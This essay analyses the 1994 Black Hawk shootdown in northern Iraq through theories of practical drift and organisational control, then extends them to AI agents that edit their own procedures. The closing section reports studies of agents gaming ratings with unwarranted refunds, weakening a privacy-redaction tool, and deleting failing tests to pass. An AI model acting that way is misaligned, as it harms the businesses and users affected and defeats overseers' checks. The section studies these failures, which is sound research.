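The enroute controller handed fighters over to the zone controller when they entered the zone, but he kept control of the helicopters. Most helicopters were flying to Zakhu and back, and the AWACS crews did not think a few minutes in the zone justified two handovers and two frequency changes.

It isn't certain that this broke a rule. Leveson writes at one point that formal procedures required the handover and at another that nobody had established a handover procedure for helicopters. The enroute controller testified that the procedures applied only to fighters and that crews had never received guidance on helicopters. But Piper quotes an AWACS manual's instruction that crews record helicopters' positions in a special logbook, every five minutes over Turkey and every two minutes over Iraq. The public parts of the accident report do not show whether anyone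 kept such a log.

The helicopter pilots did not know how little attention they were getting. They gave their destinations in code names so that Iraqi listeners could not follow them, and on 14 April they reported going from "Whiskey" to "Lima", meaning from Zakhu to Irbil. The enroute controller did not know which towns these were. After the shootdown he looked for the card that explained the names and found it in another section of the aircraft. The senior director's lawyers could not find any AWACS crew member at the home base in Oklahoma who would testify to having used the code names. The task force's commander believed they were standard on every AWACS mission. He had flown on the helicopters dozens of times, and as a passenger he had thought it obvious that the AWACS was following them.

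The operation's leaders had foreseen that training in the United States would fall behind practice in the zone, so they kept experienced instructors in Turkey. These instructors flew with each new AWACS crew on its first mission to explain how things were actually done there. Two of them were aboard the AWACS on 14 April. While the helicopters were flying, one took a break in the galley and the other read a book and took a nap.

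Leveson doubts that more attentive instructors would have made much difference, since much of what the crew did wrong was established practice. One crew member testified that an instructor had told them about the helicopters, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." The instructors were supposed to protect new crews from the gap between training and practice, but they also taught them the practice.

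Snook put some of the blame on the enroute controller's broken radar console. Because of it, the enroute controller moved from his usual seat next to the zone controller to a spare one behind the senior director. His supervisor could no longer see him, and he was too far from the zone controller to talk easily. In Snook's account, this is why the zone controller did not learn about the flight.

Leveson has two objections. Enroute controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when seated in their usual place, so the broken console cannot explain the missing handover. This enroute controller also thought the helicopters were still close to the border, so he could not have told his colleague where they were.

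The first objection is right about the handover, but the two men might still have talked more if they had sat side by side, as Leveson accepts. The second objection is weaker than it seems, because the zone controller did not need an exact position. Knowing only that two Black Hawks had left Zakhu and were somewhere over Iraq would have given him good reason to mention them when the fighters reported a low, slow contact. Snook could therefore be right that the seating mattered that morning. But the console problem was one day's bad luck, while the practice of keeping the helicopters made the zone controller's knowledge of them depend on conversation every day.

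Snook also noted that the crew had never trained as a team. Leveson replied that experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about who was responsible for helicopters. The crew's one simulator session before it deployed can't have cleared up that confusion, since its tape had no Mode I codes and didn't list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft.

### Which squadrons had the flight times

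The Air Force planned its flights weeks or months ahead. The Army's helicopter missions depended mostly on what had happened the day before, and crews often learned where they were going only when they reached Zakhu. The daily order therefore gave the helicopters' takeoff and entry times "as required", with no route inside the zone. When schedulers condensed the order into the flow sheet that fighter pilots kept on their knees, they left out the helicopters' line because it contained nothing useful to the pilots. This also removed the helicopters' Mode II codes. GAO notes that the helicopters were sending the correct codes, but the F-15 pilots had none on their sheets to check them against.

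Every evening the post at Zakhu sent a list of the next day's helicopter flights to an operations and intelligence center at Incirlik. The list arrived too late for the daily order, and the center had no procedure for passing it to the air component. An intelligence officer sent the details to squadrons that asked for them. The F-16 squadrons asked because their pilots trained at low altitude and were worried about hitting a helicopter. The F-15 squadron was across the street, but its pilots usually flew high, and according to Snook and Leveson its planners never asked.

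Wickson disagreed. He testified that his intelligence officer had asked several times for the flight plans of friendly aircraft that the squadron might not know about, including helicopters, and had received no answer. He also said the squadron had once intercepted a Russian aircraft that was not on its flow sheet, identified it correctly, and then learned that the task force's staff had known about the flight. He said there was "a lot of screaming and yelling" at meetings afterwards. Wickson had an obvious interest in blaming others. If he was telling the truth, however, the F-15 squadron had noticed that it lacked helicopter times and had tried unsuccessfully to get them, rather than simply adapting to their absence.

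The F-16 squadrons' solution worked for them, but it hid the problem from the task force's commander, who had the authority to fix it everywhere. He also flew F-16s, so he heard the helicopter times at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron received them.

The Airspace Control Order contained the missing procedure, but only for United Nations helicopters. Their flights would appear in plain language on the last page of the daily order. If the details came too late for that, the operations center would pass them on by word of mouth to the mission director, the AWACS and the fighters. Eflein reports that apparently nobody saw a need to use this section for the Army's helicopters.

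Headquarters had more information than usual about the 14 April flight, and had it earlier. The commander at Zakhu asked on 12 April for permission to fly to Irbil and a second town. The general in charge of the task force approved the request in writing the next day, and the operations center had the destinations that evening, but nobody told the air component. The F-15 pilots checked a series of sources that should have included the helicopters: the daily order, the flow sheet, the morning briefing, a handwritten sheet of last-minute changes, and a radio call to the mission director after starting their engines. They got no warning of the flight from any of these.

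### The job that disappeared

In July 1991 the task force's operations plan made the commander of its ground forces responsible for coordinating helicopters with other aircraft. The commander had to fit helicopter flights into the daily flying window. In September most of the ground forces left, their headquarters closed, and the number of aircraft increased. The US command in Europe asked for a supporting plan to match the new arrangements, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had updated the old one. The old plan stayed in force and still assigned helicopter coordination to a commander who had left.

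The Airspace Control Order in use in April 1994 was only four months old, but it was largely based on the 1991 plan. By then, key officers either did not know that the 1991 plan existed or considered it too old to apply. The task force's operations officer, a colonel, did not know that his position made him responsible for coordinating the Army's helicopters with the fighters. With nobody clearly in charge of this coordination, many people stopped thinking of the helicopters as part of the operation. The Airborne Command Element testified that, as he understood it, the AWACS tracked them "only as a courtesy".

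Some informal coordination seems to have survived for another two years. The last member of the task force's staff who actively coordinated helicopter flights with the air component left in January 1994. According to Leveson and colleagues, nobody from the helicopter detachment attended the air component's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months before the accident. An Army liaison officer arrived at Incirlik in April and was still learning how the parts of the operation fitted together.

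The operation's three years without a shootdown were therefore weak evidence that the Army and the Air Force could manage without a formal link. For most of that time, somebody had been doing at least part of the job informally. By 14 April, the services had been working without the formal link or most of the informal one for only about three months.

### Drift, exceptions and gaps

Some of the six mismatches arose because people departed from a rule, and others because a commander authorized an exception or there was no effective rule to follow.

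| Interface | Written rule | Practice | Who did not know | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of entry | Fighters search the zone first | Helicopters entered before them | F-15 pilots | Authorized exception |
| Radio frequency | Use the zone's frequency | Helicopters stayed on the enroute frequency | F-15 pilots | Authorized exception (Piper) or drift (Eflein) |
| Mode I code | Change codes on entry | Helicopters kept the outside code | Helicopter crews, who never received the rule | Gap |
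| Handover | Hand aircraft to the zone controller, though perhaps not helicopters | Enroute controller kept helicopters | Helicopter crews and the task force's commander | Drift, or a gap that crews filled |
| Flight details | None that worked for Army helicopters | Only squadrons that asked got them | F-15 pilots | Gap |
| Liaison | The job belonged to a post that had closed | Informal coordination, until early 1994 | The officer who had inherited the job | Gap |

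At four of the six interfaces, or three if Eflein is right about the radios, a decision by someone in authority helped cause the mismatch between units. Somebody let the helicopters enter before the fighters and, if Piper's account is correct, somebody also chose the helicopters' radio frequency. An officer on the air component's staff changed the Mode I rule, and the US command in Europe ordered the reorganization that removed the coordinating job. People who describe the accident as practical drift often add that nobody decided to deviate, which is mostly wrong at the level of individual interfaces. Eflein concludes that "it was the command structure that began to exempt the Army from the rules."

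Nobody seems to have decided that the helicopters and the fighters should work by incompatible rules. Each decision that led to the mismatch was about one unit or one document, and it was reasonable enough for that unit. But each time, either nobody checked with the other units that relied on the old arrangement, or nobody told them.

The handover fits Snook's theory best. Busy controllers skipped a step that seemed pointless on ordinary days, nothing bad happened, and newcomers learned to skip it too. The theory also helps explain why the exceptions were attractive, since a rule that every aircraft must wait for fighters was a burden on a supply run to Zakhu. It explains the Mode I code much less well, because the crews never had that rule and so could not have adapted it to their work. The closing of the ground headquarters was not a response to an overly strict procedure either.

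Leveson's term, asynchronous evolution, fits all six interfaces, partly because it is so general. It covers almost any mismatch that develops between two organizations after they have worked together. The term is no help in predicting which part will change first, or in explaining why. Snook does give a reason, so it is probably best to treat practical drift as one cause of asynchronous evolution and to look for others in each case. In this accident, the others included a faulty distribution list, old radios and a reorganization.

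### Why one flight exposed all six

On a short trip to Zakhu, hardly any of this mattered, because the helicopters were only just inside the zone and fighters searching the rest of it were unlikely to meet them. It made little difference if the helicopters were on the wrong frequency for a few minutes, or if the zone controller had not heard of them. An instructor on the AWACS expressed the general attitude when he testified about helicopters: "if he's going to Zakhu, I'm not that concerned about him going beyond that."

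So the safeguards shared an assumption, which made them much weaker than their number suggests. If six safeguards each fail on 1 day in 10, independently of each other, all six will fail together on one day in a million. But if all six work only while the helicopters stay near Zakhu, and the helicopters go further on 1 day in 20, all six will fail together on 1 day in 20, which is 50,000 times as often. These figures are invented, and the real safeguards were neither fully independent nor fully tied together. Still, anyone reassured by the number of safeguards over northern Iraq was overestimating their protection in a similar way.

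A flight beyond Zakhu was not enough to cause an accident. Eflein writes that the helicopters were going deeper into the zone than usual, but according to Leveson they had frequently flown that far during the previous three years. The accident on 14 April also depended on three other conditions. The helicopters were deep in the zone before any fighters had searched it. The first fighters to arrive were F-15s, and only the F-16 pilots received the helicopter times. Mountains hid the helicopters from the AWACS when the fighters came in.

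The policy letter of September 1993 may have made this combination more likely. Until then, the helicopters could fly deep into Iraq on days when the fighters did not fly. The letter required AWACS coverage for such trips, and the AWACS took off about two hours before the fighters. A helicopter crew that set out soon after the AWACS would tend to be in the zone when the first fighters arrived. If so, a rule meant to make the helicopters safer made them more likely to be in the zone with the fighters, without addressing the radios, the codes or the flight times. A count of deep flights before and after the letter would test this, but the published accounts do not give one.

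The timing of the helicopter pilots' complaints is at least consistent with this. In October 1993, a month after the letter, they protested that fighters were locking their radars onto the Black Hawks unacceptably often. The Army's commander at Zakhu testified that when the warning system went off, crews released decoys and flew for cover. The task force's operations officer was on board during one of these incidents. The pilots also argued that October that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters, but the Black Hawks didn't get new radios until after the shootdown.

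## Other explanations, and what remains without human weaknesses

Practical drift is one of four explanations of the shootdown in *Friendly Fire*. Snook's other three concern the individual pilots, the AWACS crew as a group, and the organization, which never fully brought the Army's helicopters into its air operations. Drift connects these three levels. Other people who studied the accident emphasized other causes. Several officers from the operation thought the F-15 pilots were undisciplined, while Leveson thought commanders had set too few limits and had not checked whether crews kept to them.

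### Indiscipline among the F-15 pilots

The Airspace Control Order required aircrews to report six unusual events as soon as possible to the Airborne Command Element, the officer aboard the AWACS who could stop an attack. One was any intercept of an unidentified aircraft. Officials told GAO that the rule was meant to slow an encounter down while headquarters checked the facts. On 14 April, Wickson described his radar contacts to the zone controller, but neither he nor May reported the intercept to the Airborne Command Element.

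A dispute about a week earlier had drawn attention to this duty. F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The Airborne Command Element on duty had determined that it was outside and suspected a trap. He told the pilots several times to stop and got no answer, so he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. That evening, several F-15 pilots asked him whether he was a "combat player". At the next meeting of detachment commanders, the director of operations told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. GAO could not confirm that May attended, but officials said fighter crews throughout the operation knew about the incident and the order.

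The same officer also told GAO about near-collisions, unsafe refueling and unsafe takeoffs, which had led to a safety meeting in late February or early March. The task force's commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but a senior Air Force commander had replied that he could not spare one.

The mismatches between the helicopters and the fighters had existed for months or years and affected many crews, but only one pair of pilots shot down Black Hawks. Helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters had locked their radars onto Black Hawks, but those fighters did not fire. This suggests that something about the pilots on 14 April made a difference. The comparison is imperfect because some of the earlier fighters may have been F-16s, whose pilots had the helicopters' flight times, and others may have received a normal IFF reply.

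The Accident Board's senior legal adviser partly defended the pilots. He told GAO that the Airborne Command Element already knew about the intercept and that the pilots had reason to think he was listening. He also said the operation had deteriorated so much that reporting to him "may not have been common practice". If so, the missing report was a case of practical drift. The Board also found that briefings had simplified the rules of engagement, which govern when pilots may fire. Some pilots no longer knew that they had to consider whether an unknown aircraft was in distress or carrying a defector. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement* treats as disputed both whether the pilots followed these rules and whether the rules suited the operation.

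But the evidence that crews had stopped reporting is weak. The Board did not know about the oral order when it reached its view. The Airborne Command Element on 14 April, who had done the job for four months, testified that fighter crews normally asked him for feedback when they investigated an aircraft. He had his own reasons for saying so, but the earlier dispute also looks too open to be drift, because the pilots ignored an officer's instructions over the radio and argued with him about it the same evening.

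The effect of a report is harder to judge. The Airborne Command Element testified that he thought the Black Hawks had landed in the security zone, and that he could not read the symbols on the AWACS screens. He would have had to ask the crew, and GAO found it difficult to predict whether the outcome would have been different. But a report would at least have taken time, and the fighters had plenty. According to the mission director, they could have returned to Turkey, refueled and come back before the helicopters could have left the no-fly zone to the south.

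Indiscipline is a good explanation for why the pilots fired so soon. It does not explain why they lacked the helicopters' flight times or why the Army's copy of the daily order lacked a code, since more obedient pilots would have flown with the same bad information.

### Drift as a symptom of weak control

Leveson, Allen and Storey analyzed the shootdown with a model in which accidents result from inadequate control over safety at each level of an organization. In this model, each level sets constraints, which are conditions that must always hold, on the level below it, and needs feedback to find out whether they are met. One constraint over northern Iraq was that fighter pilots had to know which friendly aircraft were in the zone.

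In her longer analysis, Leveson lists constraints that the senior commanders failed to enforce: procedures had to be consistent for everyone flying in the zone, somebody had to check that local adaptations stayed within safe limits, and the Army and the Air Force had to coordinate their equipment. She expects crews to adapt, so she thinks the important failure was that nobody above them was watching. In her view, drift was a symptom of weak control, and the crews' adaptations hid that weakness until 14 April by compensating for it.

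The division of work aboard the AWACS supports her. The air surveillance officer thought that her section identified aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controllers thought it identified unknown aircraft everywhere, and they were right under Air Force regulations. This disagreement could have arisen without anyone taking a shortcut, and a supervisor could have discovered it by asking both sides. The aftermath also supports her. According to GAO, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order within 24 hours of the shootdown. They evidently had the authority to do this before the shootdown, and it can't have been very difficult.

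Her explanation also covers the mismatches that practical drift explains badly, such as the missing code and the coordinating job that disappeared. But it can fit almost any accident, because an investigator can name a constraint afterward that would have prevented the accident and observe that nobody enforced it. The model would be more convincing if analysts used it to identify missing constraints in several operations beforehand, and accidents then happened mostly in the operations with the most gaps. Like her idea of asynchronous evolution, it also does little to explain why practice moves in a particular direction, whereas Snook's theory does explain this.

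Calling drift a symptom is therefore only partly right. Even with better supervision, the controllers would have thought it wasn't worth handing a helicopter over twice for a few minutes' flying in the zone, and would have wanted to skip the step. A good supervisor would have found out, and then either insisted on the handover or told the fighter crews about the exception. The adaptation and the missing check had different causes, and the mismatch lasted only because both were present.

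### How good is the evidence for practical drift?

Dekker's objection about where investigators look applies to Snook's theory, which he built from one accident whose outcome he already knew. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make the opposite complaint about research on unusually safe organizations. Researchers chose those organizations for their good records, so they cannot show that the practices they observed caused the safety. To learn whether drift is dangerous, researchers would need to know how much of it occurs both in organizations that have had accidents and in unusually safe ones.

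Much of the evidence about what crews normally did also comes from people under investigation, and an officer facing charges has a good reason to say that everyone did the same thing. Some of this testimony has independent support. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they too routinely kept using the outside code inside the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong. The published accounts of the handover between controllers rely much more on the AWACS crews' own word.

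Coupling is also difficult to measure. Perrow admitted that he might have partly inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents. Leveson and colleagues also criticize him for not separating the kinds of coupling that engineers distinguish, including coupling in time and coupling through data. This distinction is useful for the shootdown too. In the last eight minutes, the fighters and helicopters were tightly coupled in time, since one pilot's decision could kill the other crew almost at once, but they had almost no coupling through data because neither crew could hear the other. The danger came from this combination, which the term "tight coupling" does not fully describe.

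Bisbey wrote in 2014 that practical drift had lacked direct empirical research, and that everything known about it came from reactions to accidents. Her thesis proposes, for others to test, that a poor fit between procedures and the work leads to harmful violations by affecting how far team members share an understanding of the task, how aware they are of the current situation, and how well they coordinate. Researchers could measure all three in working teams before an accident happens.

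A more direct test would be to record how often several units follow a shared procedure, and ask each unit to estimate how often the others do. Snook's theory predicts that the estimates will be too high, and that the error will grow the longer the units go without working closely together. If units knew each other's shortcuts quite well, an important part of the theory would be wrong.

### Removing the human weaknesses one at a time

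Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004) used a more formal method, Why-Because Analysis, in *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*. They applied it to the executive summary of the Board's report and compared the result with Snook's causal analysis. The method produces a graph with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow can connect two events only if the second would not have happened without the first, a test that comes from the philosopher David Lewis.

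*Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) describes the method as objective in the sense that different groups should reach more or less the same causal conclusions, except where they disagree about which facts to connect. That exception is large for this accident, because the arguments about indiscipline and weak control are largely about which facts to include. For example, GAO found that the Board's report did not discuss the pilots' duty to contact the Airborne Command Element, so an analyst who worked only from the report's summary would not have that fact to put in the graph.

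Lewis's test is still a good way to separate the human weaknesses from the rest. Four of these weaknesses appear repeatedly in accounts of the accident. For each, we can ask whether the units' arrangements would still have been incompatible without it, and whether the pilots would still have fired. The answers are judgments about events that never happened, and we can be much more confident about the first than the second.

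Snook argues that the pilots' expectations shaped what they saw and heard. Wickson said he got only three glances at the helicopters, each shorter than 1.25 seconds. When the Board had pilots repeat the passes with real F-15s and Black Hawks, those pilots could not identify the helicopters or see the American flags on them. The passes gave Wickson and May very little information, so they relied on what they expected to see. May told investigators, "I expected to see Hinds based on the call my flight leader had made."

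But even an unbiased pilot could have reached the wrong answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot starts by giving a low-flying helicopter a 5% chance of being friendly, because the written order says that fighters enter first. A friendly helicopter fails to answer an IFF query 1 time in 10, and on a quick pass it looks like a Hind half the time. An Iraqi Hind never answers and always looks like a Hind. After one failed query and one quick pass, the odds that the helicopter is friendly are 5/95 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 1 to 380. If the pilot knows that the Army flies there regularly and starts from 90%, the same evidence leaves a 31% chance that the helicopter is friendly, which is too high for any responsible pilot to fire.

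Most of the error in this example comes from a false belief about another unit, and it doesn't require any bias in the pilot's eyesight or reasoning. The real pilots did have some reason to start from a higher figure. The officer who ran the squadrons' weekly meetings testified that he regularly reminded them that an unknown helicopter was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations. Without the bias, Wickson and May would have been more likely to admit they had not identified anything, but their information would still have pointed toward Iraqi helicopters.

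**Eagerness and rivalry.** F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown and all the fighter shootdowns over Bosnia. Two F-16s were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The task force's commander told GAO that this partly explained the F-15 pilots' haste, because involving the chain of command would have slowed the engagement and ruined their chance of a shootdown. Snook also mentions the rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots and how rarely peacetime pilots see combat, but he attributes the speed to defensive reactions that fighter pilots practice until they are automatic.

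The choice between these explanations matters because a well-trained pilot with no interest in glory could still react too fast. The testimony can't settle which is right, since the men who gave it faced possible prison sentences. If nothing had made the pilots hurry, they would probably have made another pass or followed the helicopters, and would quite likely have discovered their mistake. But the helicopters would still have been on another frequency and missing from the flow sheet.

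In Snook's group-level account, the AWACS crew was passive, had never trained together and did not act as a team. The zone controller had qualified for missions only two months earlier and had never done this job. Only four aircraft were over the zone, so the crew had little to keep it alert. A more assertive crew would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the data it needed was available on board.

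Some of the silence had other causes. The Airborne Command Element testified that he had not known what the fighter pilots meant by "engaged". He had flown in F-111 bombers, and he thought it meant the pilots were going down for a look. This was another mismatch between separately trained groups, and it would have misled even an energetic officer just as easily. The crew's lack of interest in helicopters was also normal practice, so a crew that had trained together for months might have agreed to ignore them.

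**Resting instructors.** Having the two instructors at the consoles would have made the least difference, as Leveson argued. One of them testified that he had seen helicopters beyond Zakhu before and had not thought it necessary to teach crews the code names for their destinations. An alert instructor might still have noticed the friendly returns.

| Weakness removed | Do the units' arrangements still conflict? | Do the pilots still fire? |
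|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Yes | Less likely, but possible |
| Eagerness and rivalry | Yes | Probably not, if nothing else makes them hurry |
| Passivity aboard the AWACS | Yes | Probably not |
| Resting instructors | Yes | Probably |

Without the four weaknesses, the 26 people would very likely have survived that day, but the next helicopter crew to fly to Irbil would have faced the same risk of surprising a fighter pilot. If all four had been present but the F-15 pilots had known the helicopters' route and times, they would have expected Black Hawks, and even an eager pilot would have had little reason to attack. The shootdown seems to have needed both the mismatch and at least some of the human weaknesses.

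Human psychology could still have helped to create parts of the mismatch over the preceding years, but it is an implausible cause of others. The missing code came from a fault in how the staff distributed an order, and the coordinating job disappeared in a reorganization. Psychology seems a more plausible cause of the abandoned handover, since tired or bored controllers have an obvious motive to skip a step. But a controller who never got tired could also skip it to have more time for other aircraft. Psychology probably did more to make the mismatches last. If the controllers' own explanation is true, they didn't correct the helicopters' code partly because pilots dislike being told what to do.

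Mismatches can also cause accidents when there is no operator present to be tired or eager. Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew that the legs would do this. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Every part worked as its designers had specified, but they had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other. Nothing had drifted, so the case shows only that two correct parts can be incompatible, not how parts that once fitted together become incompatible.

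### The conditions that produce a mismatch

Without the human weaknesses, four conditions remain that together allow compatible units to become incompatible.

1. Each unit keeps the changes that make its own work easier. The AWACS controllers saved two handovers on every trip to Zakhu.
2. The harm from a change falls on another unit, so the unit that made the change doesn't learn about it from its own results. The controllers' work went well, and the fighter pilots lost information they did not know existed.
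3. The units seldom depend on each other closely. If fighters had needed to talk to helicopters every morning, somebody would have fixed the radios in the first week.
4. Each unit acts on an outdated belief about what the others do. The F-15 pilots relied on the written order of entry, which the helicopters no longer followed.

If one condition is missing, a mismatch is less likely to form or to stay hidden. For example, the F-16 squadrons did not fully meet the fourth condition, because they had asked for the helicopter times.

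A simple model with invented figures shows that two units' procedures can diverge even if nobody is lazy, proud or careless. The units start with the same convention, and each has a 2% chance every month of changing it without telling the other. The chance that neither has changed it after three years is 0.98^72, or about 23%.

Suppose that the units discover and repair a mismatch only when they have to work closely together. If the chance of their doing so is 50% in any month, they will be incompatible about 7% of the time in the long run. If the chance is 2%, or about one meeting every four years, they will be incompatible about 66% of the time, and most of their meetings will go wrong.

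In this model, frequent contact increases the number of meetings that go wrong, from about one every 75 months to one every 27. The benefit is that units that meet often can discover most of the differences in their procedures on days when little is at stake. If every meeting were as dangerous as the one on 14 April, meeting more often would make things worse.

The four conditions produce a mismatch, but for an accident to happen, something must also bring the units together, and somebody must take an irreversible step before anyone corrects the false belief behind it. On 14 April, the pilots fired eight minutes after their first radar contact. Human weaknesses contributed most during those eight minutes, by making the pilots hurry and keeping the AWACS crew quiet. An automatic rule to fire at any aircraft that fails an IFF check could also leave too little time for a correction, because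 it would act faster than Wickson did, even with no rivals to beat.

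## How AI agents change their own procedures

The first of the four conditions is that each unit keeps the changes that make its own work easier. The AWACS controllers met it by dropping a handover that seemed pointless on most trips. An AI agent can meet it without getting bored, by editing its own instructions after each job and keeping the edits that raise its score.

### From one task to a saved instruction

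*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) formally describes how an agent changes itself. An agent has four parts that can change: the language model, a memory, a set of tools, and a workflow that fixes the order of the steps. Each task produces a record of the agent's actions (τ) and feedback (r), which comes from outside or from the agent's own review. An update function f takes the current parts (θ), the record and the feedback, and returns the parts the agent will start the next task with, θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). Designers choose f to maximize the total score over many tasks.

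An agent's language model can stay the same while its procedures change. The agent that does the next task may even be a fresh copy that knows nothing about the last one except what the saved instructions contain. According to *Learning by Doing* (2026), the commercial product Zep Agent Skills turns records of past tasks into versioned procedures for later ones, without training the model. The product also grades the evidence that a task succeeded, from none, through the agent's own report, to an independent check.

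One of Shao and colleagues' experiments shows how little feedback the loop needs. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated users and stored its experience in memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs record that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then started to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The rating did not include what the refunds cost the business. A human team would probably need more than one high rating before it changed its refund policy. Ten queries are too few, however, to measure the size of the change in the agent's behavior.

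An agent's saved instructions may count as either procedure or practice in Snook's sense. If the agent's notes differ from its organization's official procedure, the notes describe the agent's practice, and the gap between the two is practical drift. But if the agent can edit the official document, procedure and practice change together and there is no gap. This is closer to the case of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, in which the written standard for greasing intervals itself changed.

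### How a score can remove a useful step

Checks are obvious candidates for removal in a loop that rewards speed or low cost, because they add cost and delay and usually change nothing. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without verification. When a verifier chose among three candidate actions at every step, the agent solved 76.2% at 2.16 times the cost, and with five candidates it solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that checking a single output can multiply cost by up to 53.2 and delay by up to 28.9, though these are the worst cases among several kinds of verifier and task.

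*Sherlock* ranks verifiers by their gain in accuracy minus λ times their cost, where λ is the accuracy that one unit of cost is worth. For the coding agent with three candidates, the check adds 0.7 percentage points of accuracy and 1.16 times the baseline cost, so it is worth having only if λ is below about 0.6.

Now suppose the check also prevents failures in another team's work, and preventing them is worth b points. The organization should keep the check as long as 0.7 + b is greater than 1.16λ. The first team's formula is correct for that team, but it leaves out b. With the invented values λ = 1 and b = 2, dropping the check raises the team's score by 0.46 points and leaves the organization 1.54 points worse off.

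A loop can also remove a step that helps the agent's own team, if the step rarely matters. Suppose a check catches a serious error on 1 task in 200, and the team tests each new version of its instructions on 50 tasks. There is a 78% chance (0.995^50) that none of the 50 contains such an error. In that case, the version without the check looks as good and takes fewer steps. The test tasks play the same role as the uneventful days over northern Iraq, but an agent can get through them much faster.

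*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example of a weakened safeguard. In the study, personal-assistant agents could revise their tools and instructions during ordinary work. One revised tool removed private details only when the caller asked, although the safe default would have been to remove them every time. This causes no problem while the caller knows about the option, but a later caller who assumes the tool always removes private details will send them out by mistake.

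The loop can add checks instead of shortcuts if its score rewards catching errors. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes agents that checked other work and revised their checking skills after failures. Skills they developed from an empty library did better than a library written by people. When they started from the human-written library, revision added 6.8 points on one benchmark and 3.7 on another. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of methods for optimizing workflows, adds that a weak verifier can reward fragile tricks, while a resource-intensive one can use up most of the budget. To protect a step that helps only another team, the score would have to include that team's results.

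### Three meanings of drift

Researchers use "drift" for at least three different problems in AI agents: an agent strays from its task during one run, a constraint gets lost as work passes between agents, or an agent permanently revises its own instructions. Only the last is local adaptation in Snook's sense.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) has the best measurements of wandering within a run. Lee used records from a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. For each task, he identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by related models, and called this set the canonical path. He then compared runs in 488 cases where a model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. He measured each run's overlap with the canonical path by dividing the number of tools that were in both the run and the path by the number that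 were in either. The overlap was 0.06 higher on average for successful runs than for failed ones, and the difference was undetectable during the first half of a run.

Lee also found that each call to a tool off the path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, from a baseline of 18.1%. He interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. His method allows for some runs being more erratic than others, but it can't fully rule out the simpler explanation that agents tend to make several calls in a row to any unusual application they open, even if the first call disturbed nothing. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap when they were three-quarters done would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. He calculated this from existing records and did not test it.

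Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, study a related problem, in which a subgoal displaces the overall goal. In one example, an agent responsible for verifying answers kept rejecting good ones. They trained a separate model to monitor the work and intervene, leaving the agents themselves unchanged. This improved results across seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points for single agents, and by 5.34 points for a team with five roles. This kind of drift can ruin a run, but the next run starts from the same instructions.

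Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, are concerned with constraints that stop having any effect as a task moves between agents, memories and tools. A rule against deleting files outside one folder might become, in a summary, an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files". They propose five types of this constraint drift:

- Memory drift, where a summary omits or blurs the rule.
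- Authority drift, where permission to read becomes permission to edit.
- Information-flow drift, where private data gets into internal messages.
- Accountability drift, where nobody can later establish why an action was allowed.
- Utility-induced drift, where the system does better on its task by weakening a rule, for example by deleting a test that fails.

The five types are a proposal, and the data cover only two of them, information flow and accountability. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs. Information leaked in the final output of 27.2% of the runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. A filter on the final output cut leaks there to 2.9% of runs but didn't change the rate of leaks between agents. The replay can't show how the agents would have reacted to the filter.

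The last type, utility-induced drift, is the closest to Snook's practical drift. Whether the two are the same depends on whether the violation becomes a procedure. An agent that deletes a failing test has broken a rule once, but if it then writes "remove failing tests before reporting" in its saved instructions, every later agent that reads them may do the same.

| Meaning of drift | What changes | How long it lasts | Kind of evidence |
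|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering within a run | The agent's next actions | Until the run ends | Measured in recorded runs; Lee only estimated the gain from restarting |
| Constraints lost between agents | What the next agent is told or allowed to do | Usually until the task ends | Leaks measured in recorded runs; the five types in Li and colleagues are proposed |
| Lasting revision | Saved instructions, tools or workflows | Until somebody changes them back | Measured before and after revision, for example by Shao and colleagues |

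Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index, a single score for how far agents have moved from their early behavior. It combines 12 measures, including how consistent their answers are, which tools they use, how often they agree with each other and how often a person has to intervene. An agent's first 20 interactions are the baseline. Rath counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

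Rath's results all come from 847 simulated workflows. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, and three countermeasures together reduced drift by 81.5%. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence about how often real agents drift. The index is also a flawed measure of practical drift, because most of its parts measure change rather than harm. An agent that found a better way to do its job would lose points for using different tools, while two agents that had followed incompatible rules from the start could keep high scores.

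### What happened when agents revised their own instructions

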